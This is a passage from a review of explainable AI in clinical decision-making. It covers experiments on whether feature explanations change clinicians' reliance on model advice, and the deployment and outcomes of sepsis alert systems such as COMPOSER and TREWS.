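Clinicians tend to like explanations that match what they already think. Twelve of Rahman's 14 participants linked trust to agreement with their own reasoning. Ten of the 15 in the German study said that the SHAP chart fitted their experience. NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, came out as the most important feature, and a cardiologist said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance".

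That match is weak evidence that the model is right. Haas and colleagues trained it on records of patients whom doctors had diagnosed with worsening heart failure, and NT-proBNP is a standard test for that condition. The model probably learned to imitate cardiologists' judgments, which would explain why cardiologists recognized the result. The test set held only about 18 patients, and Haas and colleagues state that the model is not adequate for real clinical use. Yet 11 of the 15 participants said something favorable about how the SHAP chart affected their trust.

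A plausible explanation is informative only if it is less common when the model is wrong. Suppose that 25 of every 100 alerts are true, roughly the rate at the Toronto hospital, and that the explanation looks sensible for 90 percent of the true alerts and 90 percent of the false ones. A doctor who sees a sensible explanation is then looking at a true alert 25 percent of the time, exactly as before. If the explanation looked sensible for only 60 percent of the false alerts, the figure would rise to 33 percent:

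$$\frac{25\times0.9}{25\times0.9+75\times0.6}\approx 0.33$$

None of these preference studies measured how often explanations of false alarms look sensible. Many such explanations may well look sensible, since a model usually raises a false alarm because the patient really has a fast pulse or a high lactate.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Van Dort and colleagues quote a clinician who wondered whether an unfamiliar biomarker in an explanation was "utter nonsense" or something that doctors "just did not know about". Clinicians who accept only the explanations they expected would reject the dangerous asthma rule, but they would also reject the correct age pattern in the kidney disease simulation.

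In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians rated SHAP explanations on seven statements, with average scores from 3.60 to 4.60. The ranking's fit with clinical experience was among the highest-rated points. The paper warns that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit.

### Trust, experience and wrong predictions

Rahman concludes that explanations matter most when a tool is new to clinicians, and less once they have seen it perform well. Eleven of the 14 participants said trust would come from repeated use and a good record. In this view, senior staff would mainly consult explanations when a prediction surprised them, while junior staff might use them to learn.

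Rahman's forecast is plausible, but none of the participants had experience with an AI-driven tool, and only two said that the need for explanations depends on a clinician's experience. If Rahman is right, then after the first few months a hospital may gain more from telling ward staff how many recent alerts were correct than from improving the charts.

Rahman also showed participants cases in which two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert. In one, the vital sign that later set off the ward alarm was the first method's top feature but was not among the second method's three. Most participants did not mind the disagreement as long as the prediction was accurate, because either list would have sent them to the patient. But Rahman used only cases with correct predictions, whereas clinicians on a ward don't yet know whether a prediction is correct when the alert arrives.

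Bergomi and colleagues showed each doctor five patients whom the model had classified correctly, then five it had misclassified. The doctors knew that some predictions were wrong but not which ones. On average, they agreed with the model for 86 percent of patients. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted 72 percent of the wrong ones.

A prediction counted as "wrong" here if it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic. Some of those patients were probably borderline, so accepting the prediction was not always a mistake. Seeing five good predictions first may also have made the doctors less critical.

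The doctors' stated attitudes poorly predicted their behavior. Two who had described themselves as skeptical of AI each agreed with the model 90 percent of the time, while the three who said they were familiar with AI agreed least often, at 70 to 80 percent. Eye-tracking research has found a similar gap between how clinicians rate explanations and where they look.

Each doctor judged each patient's prediction only once, after seeing all three explanations. Bergomi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether doctors who accepted a wrong prediction would have accepted it without the explanations.

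## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions in experiments

To learn whether an explanation makes clinicians more likely to accept a wrong prediction, researchers need a comparison group who see the same prediction for the same patient without it.

### Separating the explanation from the prediction

In a complete experiment, clinicians judge some patients with no model, some with the model's prediction alone, and some with the prediction and an explanation. The difference between the first two conditions is the effect of the prediction, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the explanation. A study with only the first and third conditions measures only the combined effect. Each patient should appear in every condition, judged by different clinicians, so that no condition gets the easier patients.

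When clinicians estimate something on a scale, such as a risk or a dose, researchers often calculate the weight of advice. The clinician gives a first estimate, sees the model's, and then gives a final one:

$$\text{Weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final}-\text{initial}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial}}$$

If a doctor first estimates a patient's chance of survival at 40 percent, sees the model's estimate of 70 percent, and moves to 50 percent, the weight given to the model's advice is 10/30, or 0.33. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. The weight measures only influence, so a weight of 0.33 helps the patient if the model's estimate was better than the doctor's and does harm if it was worse.

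Researchers can measure over-reliance only if some of the advice is wrong and they know which. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's error with the error in the clinician's own first estimate. Clinicians over-rely if they follow the model when its estimate is worse than theirs, and under-rely if they ignore it when its estimate is better.

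Nicolson and colleagues worked with fetal age, which has a true value. A risk score is harder to grade for a single patient, since a predicted readmission risk of 24 percent is not wrong just because the patient is not readmitted. Researchers therefore usually ask clinicians for a decision, such as a dose or a yes-or-no answer, and judge it using an expert panel or the patient's later outcome.

Suppose clinicians decide whether each of 100 patients needs intensive care, and the model's advice is right for 80 and wrong for 20.

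| Condition | Correct decisions, 80 patients with right advice | Correct decisions, 20 patients with wrong advice | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Prediction alone | 68 | 11 | 79 |
| Prediction with explanation | 72 | 9 | 81 |

Adding the explanation to the prediction raises average accuracy from 79 to 81 percent, but errors among the 20 patients with wrong advice rise from 9 to 11. Clinicians make 6 of those errors without the model, so over-reliance adds about 3 errors with the prediction alone and 5 with the explanation. Bergomi and colleagues use the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a persuasive explanation of wrong advice creates unwarranted trust.

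In this example, the explanation raises clinicians' success rate from 85 to 90 percent when the model's prediction is right and lowers it from 55 to 45 percent when the prediction is wrong. The two effects cancel out if the model is right two-thirds of the time. In a hospital where it is right only 60 percent of the time, clinicians would decide correctly for 73 of every 100 patients with the prediction alone and 72 with the explanation. These totals count all errors equally, although sending home a patient who needs intensive care is usually worse than admitting one who doesn't.

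### Choosing drug doses with and without a ranking

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the few experiments with all three conditions. In it, 86 intensive care doctors chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for sepsis patients from the Boston records. Each doctor prescribed for 16 patients on a computer, the first four as practice.

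The doctors saw some patients' data alone. For others, they also saw the doses that doctors in the records had given to similar patients, a recommendation from a system called the AI Clinician, or that recommendation with a list of the five most important features. The AI Clinician assigns each patient to one of 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The list contained the features on which the patient was closest to the group's average, so it explained why the patient was in that group but not why the dose suited the group.

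The AI recommendation alone shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour from what they prescribed without help, and the recommendation with a feature list shifted them by 85 ml per hour. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted fluid doses by 70 ml per hour, which was not statistically significant. These shifts are absolute differences, so random variation alone would produce a number above zero, but the comparison between the two AI conditions is fair. Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient in every condition, so the feature list did not noticeably slow them down.

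Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the list added nothing. The recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion, and several doctors commented that the listed features made no physiological sense. The doctors rated the explanations only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained recommendations more closely, so ratings are a poor substitute for observing what clinicians do.

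This experiment measured influence on clinicians' decisions, not their quality. Experts disagree about the best doses for sepsis, so Nagendran and colleagues had no correct answer to compare the decisions with and did not label any advice as wrong.

### Two experiments on risk estimates

Two other experiments measured the weight of advice and had different results. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 physicians in Vienna estimated the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their charts. The physicians believed they were getting advice from two AI systems, one of which explained its estimates. In fact, both gave the same estimate for each patient, and the explanation was a graphic of influential factors, some fictional, with randomly generated values.

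The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the graphic and 0.35 without it, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.115). In about 30 percent of cases the physicians did not change their estimates, and when they did, they typically moved halfway toward the advice. The graphic's explanation was meaningless, but it apparently raised their trust. When Laxar and colleagues asked them months later how much they had trusted each system, those who remembered gave a median of 7 out of 10 to the one with the graphic and 4 to the one without.

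In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) found that explanations affected risk estimates. They recruited 28 healthcare workers online, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each participant used two patients' past diagnoses to estimate their chances of a coming heart attack. For one patient, the screen showed only the model's prediction of a heart attack. For the other, it also marked the diagnoses that had influenced the prediction and those whose absence had mattered.

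The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it (p = 0.002). Someone who started at 40 percent would typically have stayed there without the explanation and moved to about 59 percent with it. Although the explanation led participants to follow the advice more, most were dissatisfied with it, and one doctor said it made the decision "more of a lengthy and arduous process".

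Panigutti and colleagues used only patients for whom the model was right, so moving toward its advice was always an improvement. The experiment therefore could not distinguish participants who had weighed the explanation from those who would have been persuaded by any explanation.

The difference between the two results might come from the form of the advice. Laxar and colleagues' physicians received a percentage, which they could average with their own estimate. Panigutti and colleagues' participants received only a "yes", so the marked diagnoses may have been the only thing they could weigh. The groups of participants also differed, and only Panigutti and colleagues' explanations described a real model. Their experiment is also the weaker of the two because it had only two patients per participant.

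*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. The claim about weight is too strong for feature rankings, because neither Nagendran and colleagues nor Laxar and colleagues found that adding an explanation made clinicians give the advice more weight. Testing whether explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong requires experiments that include wrong advice.

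### Dangerous advice at a simulated bedside

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and their colleagues at Imperial College London studied 38 physicians' treatment decisions in a simulated intensive care room, with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician examined six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. A screen then showed an invented AI recommendation, and the physician could change the doses. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe because they contained extreme doses.

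The screen also showed four explanations at once: a written description of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important features, and the three past patients who had most influenced the recommendation.

The physicians said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations from being carried out automatically, compared with 29 percent of the safe ones. They would either stop or ask a senior colleague about 92 percent of the unsafe ones, which left about 6 of 76 unchallenged. The nurse then tried to talk each physician out of one decision about unsafe advice, and two junior doctors changed their minds and accepted the advice.

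Physicians sometimes rejected a recommended dose but still moved their own dose partway toward it. After unsafe advice, the physicians changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. A larger change is unsurprising because the unsafe doses were much further from what the physicians had chosen, but the weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

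Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, examined whether the explanations had helped the physicians spot unsafe AI advice. All 38 wore eye-tracking glasses, and 19 produced usable recordings. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. The explanations received 94 and 75, a difference that was not significant.

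Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not protect physicians from bad advice, and that the recommendation itself drew their attention. However, fixations rose by 25 percent for the explanations and 37 percent for the whole screen, which is not a large contrast, and the researchers acknowledge that 19 physicians were too few to detect a difference in fixations on the explanations. The physicians rated the explanations as fairly useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but those who gave higher ratings did not look at them more.

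The design also gave the explanations little chance to help. For each patient, the researchers showed the same four explanations whether the dose was safe or unsafe, so even a careful reader could not have used them to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The experiment had no condition without explanations, so their effect on the 83 percent figure is unknown. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, which made them much more obvious mistakes than a sepsis model putting a patient's risk at 8 percent when it should be 20.

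*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* reports an experiment better suited to measuring over-reliance, in which clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories. Each case came with no recommendation, a correct one or an incorrect one, and the researchers paired the recommendations with different forms of explanation. Five specialists had scored the drugs in advance, so the researchers knew which recommendations were poor. According to Nicolson and colleagues, clinicians' choices got worse when they saw explanations for incorrect recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues also cite the experiment as evidence that explanations do not protect clinicians from bad advice.

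### Complete systems with several kinds of explanation

Hospitals usually buy a whole display instead of a single chart. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested one called AICare. It shows a patient's risk over time, a list of features ranked by attention-based scores, a summary written by a language model and a comparison with other patients. Sixteen clinicians took part, 13 in kidney medicine and three in obstetrics. Each judged five real patients with AICare and five with a plain table of the same data. The study deliberately included patients for whom the model was wrong.

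Zhu and colleagues had eight clinicians at one hospital judge whether patients with kidney failure would die within a year. The clinicians were right in 29 of 40 judgments (72.5 percent) with AICare and 25 of 40 (62.5 percent) without it (p = 0.619). With AICare, accuracy rose from 56 to 80 percent among the five senior clinicians and fell from 73 to 60 percent among the three junior ones, though the junior decline is a difference of two judgments in 15.

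The model was right for 8 of the 10 patients, so clinicians who copied it would have averaged about 80 percent accuracy, more than the group achieved with its help. Screen recordings suggest that the senior clinicians checked the predictions more, inspecting points on the risk curve about 2.1 times per case, compared with 0.6 for the juniors. This fits the idea that experienced staff can use such a display to test a prediction while beginners rely on it, but only three juniors had usable recordings.

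As a group, the clinicians reported significantly lower mental workload and significantly more confidence in their judgments with AICare. The added confidence could be harmful if accuracy did not improve, and that is not yet known. There was also no version of AICare that showed the risk without the explanations, so any benefit could have come from the risk curve alone. The accuracy comparison combines cases where AICare's prediction was right with cases where it was wrong, which hides any over-reliance.

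*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports an experiment in which eight clinicians dosed insulin for 40 patients without AI, with an AI-recommended dose, and with that dose plus an explanation. A clinician's choice counted as agreeing with an expert panel's if it changed the dose in the same direction and was within 20 percent of the panel's dose. Adding the explanation improved agreement slightly, but not significantly.

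Accuracy measures can also miss drawbacks, such as extra tests. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants recommended a confirmatory test for 51 percent of the patients without strep throat when they saw an AI prediction with a display of feature contributions, and for 30 percent when they used the Centor score, a simple bedside checklist. The three AI displays in the experiment did not differ significantly from one another, so the extra tests may be due to the AI prediction rather than the list of features.

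### A contrast from medical images

Experiments on medical images are often larger, but they use different explanations, which highlight regions of a picture, show similar pictures or describe the picture in words. A doctor can look again at a highlighted patch of skin, which is a different task from judging whether a bar for lactate is the right length.

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images. The average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the model's prediction, and 14.3 days when the model also showed similar parts of images from its training data. The improvement from adding these explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). All the clinicians saw the explanations last, so practice may account for part of that improvement.

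Individual clinicians varied widely around the averages. One agreed with the model's estimates 49 percent of the time before seeing the explanations and 98 percent afterward, while another's agreement fell from 97 percent to 69. Some became less accurate. Nicolson and colleagues found that nothing they knew about the participants beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Participants who said afterward that the explanations had helped had usually improved, whereas Nagendran and colleagues found the opposite for ratings in intensive care.

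In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. They randomly assigned each physician to see the model's prediction and confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5 percent of cases. The prediction alone raised this by about 26 percentage points and adding a written explanation raised it by about 18, but the difference between the two was not significant.

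About one in five of the model's predictions was wrong, and these barely lowered the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall even if they followed the bad advice. Counting how often they adopted the model's wrong diagnosis would show whether they did. Nagendran and colleagues cite an earlier study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10 percent disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem.

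Xu and colleagues also call a participant "deferential" if all of their correct answers came on cases where the AI was right. A physician with an 11.5 percent success rate who never looked at the AI would still miss any two given cases about 78 percent of the time, and could be labeled deferential if the AI was wrong on both. The label therefore works better for comparing groups than for describing one person. Among physicians given written explanations, the share labeled deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the researchers suggest systems might ask users for their own diagnosis first.

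The same project tested 623 members of the public on telling melanoma from harmless moles, and the pattern in the worked example appeared in real data. Each person saw ten right AI predictions and two wrong ones. Average accuracy rose by 7.7 points with the written explanation and by 4.8 with the prediction alone. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the written explanation and by 14.6 with the prediction alone. By these figures, the written explanation would have been worse than the prediction alone if the AI had been right less than about 57 percent of the time.

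Some models are systematically wrong, as the Pittsburgh pneumonia rule would have been if a hospital had used it to send asthma patients home. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues used case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure to test whether explanations help clinicians notice such a bias. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that among 457 clinicians, a biased model with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognize the bias. That drop combines the effects of the biased prediction and the explanation, so it doesn't measure the harm from the explanation alone.

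### Why reviews disagree

Two reviews from 2026 differ greatly on how often explanations improve clinicians' performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse than with an AI that gave no explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinical decisions reported better diagnostic performance.

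Part of the gap probably arises because the imaging studies mostly compared clinicians' accuracy before and after they received the AI's help, which counts the benefit of the prediction toward the explanation. This can greatly overstate the explanation's effect. In Nicolson and colleagues' study of ten clinicians, a before-and-after comparison would have found that an explained model reduced the average error by 9.2 days, but the prediction alone accounted for 7.8 of those days.

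## Explanations in systems that hospitals use

In the best experiments, clinicians saw some predictions with an explanation and some without, so the researchers could tell what the explanation added. Hospitals instead install risk models as part of a package, which for sepsis systems such as COMPOSER and TREWS included a score, an alert, a list of reasons and staff training. If patients then do better, any part of the package could be responsible.

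### What clinicians see beside the score

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how COMPOSER works in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health. Every hour, its neural network uses laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and current medication to estimate each patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next four hours. The software writes the score and the features that contributed most into the patient's record. If the score is above the threshold, a nurse who opens the chart sees a warning that lists the top features. The nurse then selects "no infection suspected", "sepsis treatment/workup in progress" or "will notify MD immediately", and can message the doctor from the same window.

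The team sent the alert to nurses because nurses open charts often. An emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and could miss a message that appears only in an open chart. The reasons are therefore for a nurse deciding whether to interrupt a doctor. The study's main text describes where the reasons appear but not how the software picks them. The choice of method matters because, in the Brisbane ward alarm study, the explanation methods almost never agreed on a patient's top three features.

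COMPOSER also withholds a prediction when the patient's data look unlike its training data, for instance because of an entry error or missing values. It labels these cases "indeterminate," according to *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*. Boussina and colleagues cite an earlier finding that this cut false alarms by 75 percent. In experiments, explanations did little to help clinicians spot bad advice, but withholding a doubtful prediction doesn't rely on a busy nurse to notice the problem.

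TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is another sepsis alert. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, studied it at a 285-bed community hospital in the northeastern United States. After an alert, a doctor opens a TREWS page in the patient's record and confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or pauses it until more information arrives. The page also lists the measurements in the model with the patient's values. It puts a star beside the most important measurements, but it shows no scores and does not rank them.

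To choose the stars, the software replaces one value at a time with the population average and recalculates the risk:

$$I_j=\big|f(x_1,\dots,x_j,\dots,x_M)-f(x_1,\dots,\bar{x}_j,\dots,x_M)\big|$$

Here $f$ is the predicted risk, $x_1$ to $x_M$ are the patient's values and $\bar{x}_j$ is the average for feature $j$. The features with the largest changes get stars. This takes one extra calculation per feature, but it can miss features that substitute for each other. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 40 percent if either lactate or breathing rate is high, and 10 percent if both are near average. For a patient with high values of both, replacing either one alone with its average leaves the risk at 40 percent. Neither feature gets a star, although together they account for all 30 extra points. Shapley values would give each of them 15 points. For a boosted-tree score such as eCARTv5, a hospital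 could calculate Shapley values quickly with TreeSHAP.

A star also doesn't show whether a value raises or lowers the risk, because the formula keeps only the size of the change. A low lactate that lowers the risk and a fast pulse that raises it can both get stars. A doctor can usually tell which is which because the values are on the same page.

After hearing from clinicians, the TREWS developers also made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it alerts, so the doctor who responds can find something wrong at the bedside. This delays the warning, but Henry and colleagues think it probably helped clinicians accept the alerts.

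A person has a larger role in Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital. The system updates risk scores every hour and checks every five minutes for patients who meet the criteria for sepsis. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a review, reports that in a six-month pilot an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria and 7 were at high risk. The program created a new job, the Sepsis Watch nurse. Themes in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, an interview study of the program, included the value of human communication and gaps in staff knowledge of the tool.

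Work on Sepsis Watch also led Sendak, Elish and colleagues (2019) to question, in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, how far an interpretable model can ensure transparency, accuracy and accountability in practice. They argue that developers can pursue these goals in other ways. A conversation with a nurse who has looked at the patient can cover things that a chart of model inputs leaves out.

### Whether patients did better

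Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. They used the earlier data to forecast the share of the later patients who would have died without the system, allowing for season, age, severity of illness and how busy the departments were. The forecast was 11.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 9.8 to 13.0, but 9.5 percent died, about 22 fewer deaths than expected. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended early tests and treatments was 53.4 percent, compared with a forecast of 48.4 percent.

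A small error in the forecast would change the estimated benefit a lot. Mortality before the launch was 10.3 percent, so the unadjusted fall was 0.8 points, less than half the estimated 1.9. Some adjustment is reasonable because the period after the launch ran from December to April, and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two sites, and no department went without the system during the same months for comparison.

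Nurses immediately notified a doctor for about 55 percent of the alerts. Those patients got antibiotics sooner, perhaps partly because nurses called about the patients who looked sickest. In earlier tests at the same threshold, only about 20 percent of alerts were for patients with sepsis. If that also held after the launch, nurses called a doctor about at least 35 of every 80 false alerts, with the reasons displayed. A call about a sick patient without sepsis isn't necessarily a mistake, but it takes up a doctor's time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Boussina and colleagues did not measure the effects on patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

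The evidence for TREWS comes from five hospitals where 6,877 patients met the criteria for sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95 percent interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. This result compares faster and slower responses to the same system. The researchers did not randomize the response, and clinicians may respond fastest when sepsis is obvious or the shift is quiet.

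There is less evidence for Sepsis Watch. According to the review that describes its pilot, the system improved compliance with sepsis treatment standards, but the percentages in the review are from before the system was introduced. Boussina and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no published results on patient outcomes.

Some randomized trials have tested sepsis alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts in emergency care and found three that measured real-world effects. One was a trial in Thailand that assigned groups of patients to an alert or to standard care. Boussina and colleagues cite two smaller randomized studies, including one of the sepsis score built into Epic's record software. In a large external validation, that score was poor at distinguishing septic patients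 from others.

| Alert | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER | After the launch, against a forecast from earlier months | 9.5% of sepsis patients died, against 11.4% expected |
| TREWS | Alerts confirmed within three hours, against the rest | Mortality 3.3 points lower |
| Alert in Thailand | Randomized groups, against standard care | 68% got antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% |
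| Alert for 142 intensive care and ward patients | Randomized patients | Fewer deaths and shorter stays |
| Epic's sepsis score | Randomized, at one center | More days alive and out of hospital in the first 28 |

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a larger pooled analysis of 18 studies, had a similar result. It found a 19 percent lower risk of death with an alert system (95 percent interval 9 to 29), but no clear difference in admissions to intensive care.

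None of the comparisons in the table separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the alert. The TREWS comparison comes closest because the same system served both groups of patients, but the groups differed in the speed of the response, not in the display.

Detecting a small effect of the reasons on treatment or survival would take a large trial. If adding the reasons to a sepsis alert raised the share of patients who get antibiotics within an hour from 68 to 71 percent, a trial would need about 3,700 patients in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Enrolling them would take about two and a half years at the rate of sepsis cases in the San Diego study. Detecting a fall in mortality from 9.5 to 9.0 percent would take more than 50,000 patients in each group.

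A trial that measured whether nurses pass on the alerts would be far quicker. If showing the reasons changed the share passed on from 55 to 45 percent, about 780 alerts would be enough to detect the change, and COMPOSER produces 235 a month. Such a trial would show only that the reasons affect behavior. To learn whether they help nurses pass on the right alerts, researchers would have to analyze true and false alerts separately, and true alerts would accumulate slowly.

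### Who uses the reasons

Clinicians respond to TREWS alerts unusually often. Over two years at five hospitals, the system produced 31,591 alerts across 469,419 patient encounters. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 percent of the alerts, and for 73 percent within three hours. Henry and colleagues write that clinicians typically respond to 6 to 45 percent of alerts from other systems, unless a hospital has dedicated staff to respond to them.

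Interviews suggest the stars were not the main cause. Henry and colleagues spoke to 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, as the hospital's old alert had done. They did not expect knowing the logic behind a particular alert to change their decisions, and they did not have time to explore the feature-importance display.

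These clinicians had other reasons to trust TREWS. They had watched it work on many patients, and colleagues had recommended it. Some also wanted to see which patients the developers had tested it on. They said that trial evidence, or seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert, could persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared. Most participants in the Australian intensive care interviews also said that trust would come from repeated use.

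The study is limited to one hospital with a successful system, and the interviewers belonged to the research team. The developers had also met staff before the launch, answered their questions and changed the system in response, so clinicians there may have needed less information from the screen than clinicians elsewhere.

*End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* reports interviews with five resident doctors and five nurses about another system, ESS. Several liked its color highlights and being able to order laboratory tests directly from it. But the lack of specific information about why alerts fired was a major drawback, and more experienced clinicians often found the alerts intrusive and sometimes unnecessary.

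The two sets of interviews are compatible. Clinicians have good reason to ask what triggered their alerts when the alerts are frequent and seem unfounded, but they may not need to ask when alerts are fewer and better and the patient's values appear on the same page. If so, improving alerts would reduce the demand for explanations more than improving explanations would compensate for poor alerts.

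Even an accurate list of reasons may tell clinicians little that is new. *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system* gives early results from a hospital that surveyed staff after each alert from a machine-learning sepsis system. Answers came from 132 nurses and 83 providers (doctors and advanced practice staff) within six hours of an alert. Only 20 percent of the nurses and 10 percent of the providers had found anything new about the patient after responding to the alert. Those who called the alert unhelpful said that irrelevant findings or abnormalities they already knew of had triggered it.

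In these early results, 28 percent of nurses and 6 percent of providers said the alert had changed how they managed the patient. The final figures were 30 and 9 percent. The share of providers who called an alert helpful rose from 13 percent at six hours to 33 percent at 48 hours, but only 30 providers answered the later survey, and they may have differed from those who didn't.

A feature ranking usually puts the most abnormal measurements near the top, and a doctor who knows the patient has probably already noticed them. The list could be more useful to a nurse or covering doctor meeting the patient for the first time. That might explain some of the gap between nurses and providers, although the survey asked about the whole alert, not a list of reasons.

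Clinicians may also never see material that they have to click to open. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* surveyed 92 doctors in training at an academic health system. Of the 80 who knew about the sepsis alert, nine had used the advisor tool linked to it, and 23 did not know they could open the advisor from the alert. A hospital that puts its explanations on a second screen should probably expect similar numbers, although the advisor is not a feature ranking.

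### A count of people who opened SHAP charts

Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, counted how many hospital staff open SHAP explanations in everyday work. Their system, at a 671-bed teaching hospital in Taiwan, schedules nurses and does not predict clinical risk. A random forest predicts how much work each nurse can take on, using 18 features such as fatigue, experience and recent overtime, and an optimization program then assigns the shifts. All 156 nurses had an hour of training that covered how to read SHAP values.

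Of the 156 nurses, 82 (53 percent) looked at their explanations at least once per scheduling cycle. Staff answering an alert in the middle of a shift would probably look less often, because the nurses had a personal interest in their own shifts and weeks in which to look.

Shia and colleagues measured whether nurses viewed the explanations, but they acknowledge that nobody tested whether the nurses interpreted the rankings correctly. In a survey, 122 nurses said the explanations had helped them understand their assignments, 40 more than looked at them regularly. Some may have learned enough from one look, but others may have been expressing approval of a popular system. Nurses who used the explanations more were also more satisfied with the system (a correlation of 0.46), but Shia and colleagues point out that satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look.

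The SHAP values explain the random forest's estimate of a nurse's capacity, but the optimization program assigns the shifts, and it also takes into account minimum staffing, rest rules and other nurses' preferences. A SHAP chart can therefore give only part of the reason for a shift. Yet one nursing manager said that complaints had fallen, and that the way to answer a nurse who questioned an assignment was to show the SHAP explanation. An incomplete explanation can still persuade staff, and on a ward this could lead them to accept a wrong alert.

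### Explanations in published sepsis models

Published sepsis models often come with explanations, but much less often with evidence that anyone has used them. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) found explanations, mostly global feature rankings, in 64 of 75 studies, but few links between those explanations and clinicians' decisions. Only three of the 75 studies evaluated a model prospectively, on patients followed from the start of the evaluation.

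The rankings also come from a narrow set of patients. Of the 75 studies, 69 used MIMIC, the Boston hospital records. The features highlighted most often were familiar signs of severe illness, such as age, lactate, organ dysfunction and the use of drugs to raise blood pressure. When many models trained on overlapping patients rank lactate highly, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among models trained on separate patients.

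Most of the studies could not test whether an explanation changed a decision, because they analyzed old records and involved no clinicians. Only a minority provided an online calculator, code or a working copy of the model that a hospital could try on its own patients.

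## What a hospital validation has to show

Few published sepsis models reach the point where a hospital decides whether to use them. A hospital making that decision should check the model before the explanation, because an accurate explanation does not improve the model's predictions.

### Values that arrive too late

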